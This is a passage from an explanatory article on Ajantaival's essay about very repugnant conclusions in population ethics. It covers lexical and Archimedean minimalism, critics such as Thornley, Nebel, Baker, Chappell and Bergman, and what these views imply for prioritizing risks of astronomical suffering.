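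If any two populations can be ranked, then one life with an extra second of pain is worse than a trillion lives without it. Otherwise, some populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This incomparability would be unusual. Thornley compares a contract for 40 hours of work a week with one that is a minute shorter. At equal pay, the longer contract is worse. A raise might make it incomparable with the shorter one, and a larger raise would make it better. In the population case, adding more of the slightly better lives can make the two populations incomparable, but no number of added lives makes their population the better one.

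A threshold without a sharp break doesn't solve this by itself. In the example with a range from −60 to −40, small differences add up everywhere inside the range. The sequence from −61 to −39 must still fail somewhere, so it fails at an edge of the range, between −61 and −60 or between −40 and −39.

Defenders can answer that the edges are blurred as well. Ajantaival refers to lexical views without abrupt breaks that Vinding and the philosopher Simon Knutsson have described. Knutsson uses many-valued logic, in which a statement can be something other than true or false. If "this suffering is unbearable" can be partly true, there may be no single step at which the pattern fails. Thornley assumes classical logic to keep the discussion manageable, since completeness and transitivity each have many versions outside it. The dilemma therefore doesn't rule out Knutsson's reply, but anyone who uses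 that reply has to give up classical logic when comparing outcomes.

Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, finds lexical priority harder to accept among bad lives than among good ones. Baker thinks it plausible that ten billion barely bad lives are no worse than one hellish life, but not that the same is true of ten billion "terrible-but-not-quite-hellish" lives. The lexical offsetting view in Ajantaival's comparison also has a threshold for suffering, so this problem doesn't favor either side, but it does make the lexical solution to the Archimedean problem harder to accept.

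Thornley argues that Archimedean views face their own dilemma. A long life of great highs and lows that is barely good overall will become bad if pain is added one second at a time. At some point, a single added second turns a life that improves the world into one that doesn't, and any number of lives of the first kind is better than any number of the second. Thornley concludes that the lexical dilemma gives little reason to become an Archimedean.

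This second argument assumes that some lives are good, so it doesn't apply to Archimedean minimalists. The only break on their view is between a life with no suffering and a life with some. Baker finds it quite acceptable to have a break between bad things and things that aren't bad. Ajantaival cites Thornley only for the definition of Archimedean views and doesn't mention this advantage of Archimedean minimalism, the version he likes less. That version avoids both of Thornley's dilemmas but implies that the small hell is preferable. Lexical minimalism avoids that implication but faces the lexical dilemma.

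### The choice of lexical opponents

Ajantaival's lexical offsetting view has to trade unbearable suffering for something that seems trivial. Some views of this type do, but Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, develops one that may not. Nebel gives each life two scores, *i* for important goods such as friendship, knowledge or autonomy, and *t* for trivial ones such as mild pleasures. Each population's scores are the sums over its members. Population X is at least as good as population Y if either of these holds:

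1. *i*(X) − *i*(Y) > Δ
2. *i*(X) ≥ *i*(Y), and either *t*(X) ≥ *t*(Y) or [*i*(X) − *i*(Y)] / [*t*(Y) − *t*(X)] > Δ/δ

Here Δ is the size of an important advantage that no trivial loss can cancel, and δ is the largest trivial loss that an important gain of exactly Δ outweighs. If Δ is 10 and δ is 1,000, and X is ahead by 11 on the important score, X is better however far behind it is on the trivial one. If X is ahead by only 5, it is better when it trails by 400 trivial units, but the two populations are incomparable when it trails by 600.

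This view avoids the VRC. Barely good lives have an important score of zero and terrible lives have a negative score, so together they can never be better than excellent lives. The view still accepts terrible lives in return for enough important goods, but Nebel argues that even the smallest important good might be substantial. Autonomy might be something a person either has or lacks, and a life might count as good in the important way only if it combines close relationships, understanding, beauty and accomplishment. If so, the brief snatch of Mozart is a poor example of what people gain. Ajantaival mentions Nebel's paper in a note as one way to formalize higher and lower goods, but doesn't test this view.

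He could reply that a series of tiny changes must lead from a life without autonomy to a life with it, so one tiny change is sometimes decisive. Nebel answers that the point where this happens is vague, just as it is vague when a life becomes excellent. Lexical minimalists need a similar answer about unbearable suffering, so triviality doesn't clearly count against one side more than the other. The remaining objection is that Nebel's view lets goods for some people make up for other people's unbearable suffering.

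As Ajantaival defines it, the lexical offsetting view assumes that enough higher goods can make up for unbearable suffering, but someone can reject this assumption and still believe that happiness is good. Baker calls one such lexical view the Somber View. On this view, good lives make the world better and can outweigh mildly bad ones, but a population with enough hellish lives is bad however many wonderful lives it also contains. It avoids the VRC, and unlike minimalism, it can rank a blissful population with a few pinpricks above a small hell.

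Baker rejects the Somber View because it implies the RC, faces the problem of nearly identical bad lives, and tends to favor extinction, since the future will probably contain many hellish lives. Lexical minimalism shares the last two problems, at least when we set aside the good that people do for others. Someone moved mainly by the horror of trading extreme suffering for pleasure could therefore adopt the Somber View and still believe that happiness has value.

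## Reception in effective altruism and the case for prioritizing s-risks

By May 2026 the essay had 78 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, more than any other post by Ajantaival, but it was his only post there without a comment. Readers argued about its ideas elsewhere, mostly under his other posts.

Ajantaival submitted the essay to the writer Elliot Temple, who was looking for errors in other people's work. Temple objected to its description of Archimedean views, that "quantity can always substitute for quality", because it was unclear whether "quality" meant a larger pain or a different kind of thing altogether. Ajantaival responded to some of Temple's points but declined a longer debate for lack of time. The wording is ambiguous, but the essay's comparison of views doesn't depend on it.

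In 2024 Ajantaival self-published the essay and five others as a free book, edited by Magnus Vinding. Clark Wolf, a philosopher at Iowa State University, praised it as a "badly needed corrective" and added that readers with reservations about a thoroughgoing minimalism would benefit too. The other endorsement came from Jonathan Leighton, director of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. Ajantaival cites both, and both were likely to be sympathetic, so their praise is little evidence of how the argument fares with people who believe in positive value.

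### Whether death is good for the victim

The essay was used in an argument about killing. In May 2022, Ajantaival posted a piece on "experientialist" minimalism, which counts only bad experiences. A commenter named Mathers asked whether this view implies that a painless murder is always good for the victim. On this view, even a painful murder might be good for someone if the rest of their life would have contained more pain than the killing.

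Mathers gave the example of children shot by the Nazis. Someone who holds the view can still condemn the killers, but the children no longer seem to have been wronged, and the only victims are people who suffer indirectly. Mathers exempted minimalist views based on frustrated preferences, on which a murder can be bad for someone who wanted to live.

A defender who had given Ajantaival feedback on the piece suggested that the badness of an experience might depend on the rest of the person's life. For example, years of painful work toward a goal might be worse if the person dies before reaching it. The defender also pointed out that philosophers since Epicurus have denied that death is bad for the person who dies.

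Another commenter thought this understated the problem, because Epicureans say only that death isn't bad for you, while this view implies that continuing to live is. Someone walking past a drowning child could then reason that the child would suffer more in a normal life than by drowning, so letting the child drown is in the child's interest.

The defender replied that death is never good on a minimalist view, only less bad, as when someone puts down a moose that a car has fatally injured. In practice there would be many reasons to save the child, including what the child might do for others, and minimalists can also accept a duty to rescue. The defender then cited Ajantaival's essay and asked for a comparison. Classical utilitarians would also have to let the child drown if the rest of its life would be slightly bad overall. Worse, suppose we could free someone from extreme torment and give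 them an untroubled life. Classical utilitarianism implies that we should leave them in torment if doing so would eventually lead to enough bliss, even while they beg us to stop the torment.

The torment case is a real problem for classical utilitarians. The drowning case is a weak parallel, because classical utilitarians accept that verdict only for a life that would be bad overall. Experientialist minimalists accept it, other things being equal, for any child whose future holds more suffering than the drowning, which is nearly every child. The essay doesn't help much here, because its tables cover adding lives and changing welfare levels, and none of the cases involves ending a life that would have been happy.

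When asked about the value of extending lives, Ajantaival conceded that experientialist minimalism shares the Epicurean view of death if we consider only the person's own sake. He added that we should remember how narrow that perspective is.

### Whether an empty world would be best

The same reasoning implies that no world can be better than an empty one, because on a minimalist view the best possible value is zero, and a world without sentient beings already has that value. Rohin Shah, another commenter, called this conclusion a very easy theorem to prove and said that Ajantaival accepted it.

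Ajantaival accepted it for the views in that post, which were purely consequentialist and counted only experiences. But he thought the summary left out too much. A world full of untroubled beings would be just as perfect as an empty one, and he argued that minimalists have strong practical reasons to work toward that world, by cooperative and nonviolent means. He also said endorsing the end of a near-perfect paradise worried him, even in theory. Other minimalists can object to a sudden end of the world because it would frustrate preferences, cut lives short or violate rights.

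Richard Chappell, whose example of a blissful world with one stubbed toe was discussed earlier, was much more critical. He edits a public website on utilitarianism and was defending a guest author who had rejected the idea that there are no positive goods. He said that the idea lacks basic justification and that someone might act on it in horrific ways. Total utilitarianism could also permit killing everyone, but only if the killer then created enough happiness to make up for it, which would be much harder than the killing itself.

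Ajantaival gave several replies:

- Offsetting utilitarians have a destructive ideal of their own, which is to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure.
- People judge the end of the world while living in it, so a preference for the status quo may distort their judgment. A fairer test is whether it would be bad never to create such a world.
- A naive believer in positive goods could also turn to violence, for instance against people whose values seem to stand in the way of happiness. Karl Popper warned that governments pursuing happiness were likely to commit atrocities.

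Chappell's worry about misuse concerns the effects of believing a theory, so it can't show that the theory is false. But the first reply doesn't answer the worry, since nobody today can convert the universe into pleasure, whereas somebody could try to kill a lot of people. The appeal to Popper is more relevant because it concerns harm that people could do.

### The later debate about extreme suffering

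Aaron Bergman gave another answer in the autumn of 2025, arguing that nobody can end all sentience. Killing every human would leave wild animals, and if all life on Earth were killed, it could evolve again. So the violence that Chappell fears wouldn't achieve the theory's goal. This gives some reassurance that the theory wouldn't recommend such violence, but a confused believer might still commit it.

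Bergman was defending a different theory from Ajantaival's. On Bergman's view, happiness is good and can make up for ordinary suffering, but no amount of it can make up for the most extreme suffering. Bergman first argued that utilitarians can accept this. Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare impartially and choose the largest total, but that doesn't require welfare to behave like ordinary numbers. We could instead describe each world by a pair of numbers, one for catastrophic suffering and one for ordinary welfare. The world with less catastrophic suffering would be better, and ordinary welfare would matter only when two worlds had the same amount of it. We could still add worlds together and rank them, but a world at (1, 1,000,000) would be worse than an empty world at (0, 0).

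Bergman argued that extreme suffering is like this by imagining a perfectly rational and self-interested being who will live through every life in the world. He asked whether any later happiness, however great, could persuade this being to go through 70 years of the worst torture imaginable. Bergman would refuse, and thinks a rational version of himself would too. He acknowledged that this is an appeal to intuition and not a proof.

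The replies concentrated on the threshold. One commenter described the most intense suffering that happiness can still outweigh, together with enough happiness to outweigh it. Now make the suffering very slightly worse, so that it crosses the threshold, and make the happy population a trillion times better off. Bergman's view implies that this change is for the worse, however much happier everyone else becomes. Another commenter compared two futures:

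- 70 years of suffering beyond the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives
- the same suffering for one hour less, followed by a trillion humans and a trillion pigs who all suffer just short of the threshold

Bergman's view seems to favor the second. He replied that the two kinds of suffering might feel radically different even if they look close on paper. After more thought, he said he had moved "nontrivially", though not all the way, toward thinking he was wrong about extreme suffering. This does not affect his claim that utilitarianism permits the view.

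Bergman didn't rely on Ajantaival's comparison of repugnant conclusions. A commenter recommended the book, but for its chapter on whether minimalists should want to destroy the world. Chappell, who also joined the discussion, gave almost no credence to any theory on which the end of the world is better than a near-utopia with some severe suffering. He preferred to look for a theory on which benefits can make up for such suffering when the alternative is that no one exists, but can't always do so in other cases.

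Critics have also attacked lexical priority directly. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends the utilitarian view that enough tiny discomforts are worse than one case of torture. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects that lexical views are open to "philosophical mugging" because they always put preventing extreme suffering first. Bergman accepts something close to this, and thinks we should pursue any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however small. Like the sequence objection, these arguments challenge lexical minimalism but not the Archimedean version.

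### From the essay to s-risks

These disputes matter in practice because the future could be enormous. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space wastes an astronomical number of possible good lives. He concluded that, for a total utilitarian, settling space at all matters even more than settling it soon, and that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian and held a similar view, that the absence of sentient life is a tragedy and we should create the largest and happiest population we can.

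On a minimalist view, lives that never begin are no loss in themselves, so the main concern about the far future is s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In 2021 Ajantaival said that whether goods can outweigh extreme suffering matters greatly for our priorities. He thought the choice between lexical and Archimedean minimalism mattered much less, because both have roughly the same practical implications, for example about ideal population sizes.

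It is tempting to read the 2022 essay as the start of an argument for s-risk work:

1. The XVRCs of minimalist views are less repugnant than those of offsetting views.
2. So minimalism is more plausible.
3. So future happiness can't make up for extreme suffering.
4. So reducing s-risks is more important than creating happy lives.

Ajantaival argues for the first two claims and says at the outset that population axiology matters greatly for our priorities, but doesn't argue for the rest. The third claim follows if minimalism is true, but Ajantaival argues only that minimalism has an advantage. Someone could accept that advantage and still think offsetting views are more likely to be correct, perhaps because of the drowning child.

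The third claim also doesn't require minimalism. Vinding (2022) makes the same point in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. Bergman's view and Baker's Somber View both support the claim while treating happiness as good. Ajantaival could therefore lose the argument about whether happiness has value and still have a case for most of the s-risk priorities he wants.

The case for working on s-risks does not require even the claim that nothing outweighs extreme suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90 percent chance of a future with a quadrillion lives at welfare +100 and a trillion at −100, and a 10 percent chance of no future lives. We can either raise the chance of the populated future to 91 percent or ensure that it contains none of the terrible lives if it comes about. The table gives the change in expected value, in trillions of units.

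| View | Raise the chance to 91 percent | Prevent the terrible lives |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | +999 | +90 |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | +900 | +9,000 |
| Archimedean minimalism | −1 | +90 |

If happiness and suffering count equally, the extra percentage point is worth about 11 times as much as preventing every terrible life. If suffering counts 100 times as much, preventing those lives is worth ten times as much as the extra point, although the future is still very good overall on this view. A commenter on Bergman's post similarly argued that someone who thinks a second of the worst pain can be outweighed, but only by trillions upon trillions of years of bliss, will act much like someone who thinks it can't be outweighed at all.

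The table also leaves out most of what an actual decision would depend on, including how likely such suffering is and whether anything we do now could reduce it. Even a committed minimalist might find that the same money prevents more suffering on factory farms. The −1 in the bottom row also doesn't include what people do for others. If future people would relieve a lot of suffering among wild animals, for example, minimalists could have good reason to want humanity to survive.

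Uncertainty between the theories doesn't settle the matter either. MacAskill has suggested that someone evenly split between classical and strict negative utilitarianism should give suffering twice its usual weight. With the numbers above, averaging the top and bottom rows gives +499 for the extra percentage point and +90 for prevention, so survival still comes out well ahead. Bergman objects that this method favors the total utilitarian from the start, because it adds up the two theories' verdicts as if they were amounts of welfare. If a theory holds that no happiness can outweigh severe suffering, giving happiness half or double its usual weight doesn't change its verdict. He suggests imagining a bargain between the theories, which would probably put some resources toward reducing suffering. This supports doing some s-risk work, but not making it the top priority.

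### Whether the future could resemble the VRC

In the 2021 debate, Ajantaival warned that people who accept the VRC in theory might accept similar trades when settling space. His main critic thought such a future was very unlikely because it would require a vast number of lives barely worth living, while future beings could probably be far happier than we are. If a happy human life today is worth 10 and future lives could reach 1,000, the critic said, it would be surprising if creating lives worth less than 1 were the best way to maximize total happiness.

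Michael St Jules disagreed, arguing that the most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to use huge numbers of tiny minds, perhaps about as complex as an insect's brain. Larger brains are harder to build and may contain many connections that add no pleasure, while small ones are easier to run in parallel. If a brain a million times larger feels only a thousand times as much pleasure, then using its material to make a million small brains would produce a thousand times as much pleasure in total. Classical utilitarians who controlled enough of space might therefore create the small minds instead of much happier lives, and neglect s-risks in the process. The result would be close to the very repugnant conclusion (VRC).

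St Jules didn't consider this the most likely future, and thought it improbable unless classical utilitarians gained control of large regions of space. He also noted that larger minds might use resources more efficiently, since every mind needs a container and connections to other things. The argument also assumes that minds this small are conscious. It supports the possibility of a VRC-like future, but we would need to know much more about how pleasure depends on brain size before calling that future likely.

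Ajantaival replied that his concern didn't depend on tiny benefits. If enough barely good lives can justify a hell, then very happy lives can justify a much larger one, which he considered the greater danger. His reply makes the practical worry more realistic, but also moves it further from the essay's examples. A future of wonderful lives alongside terrible ones is much closer to the trade that the critic expected most people to accept more easily than the VRC.
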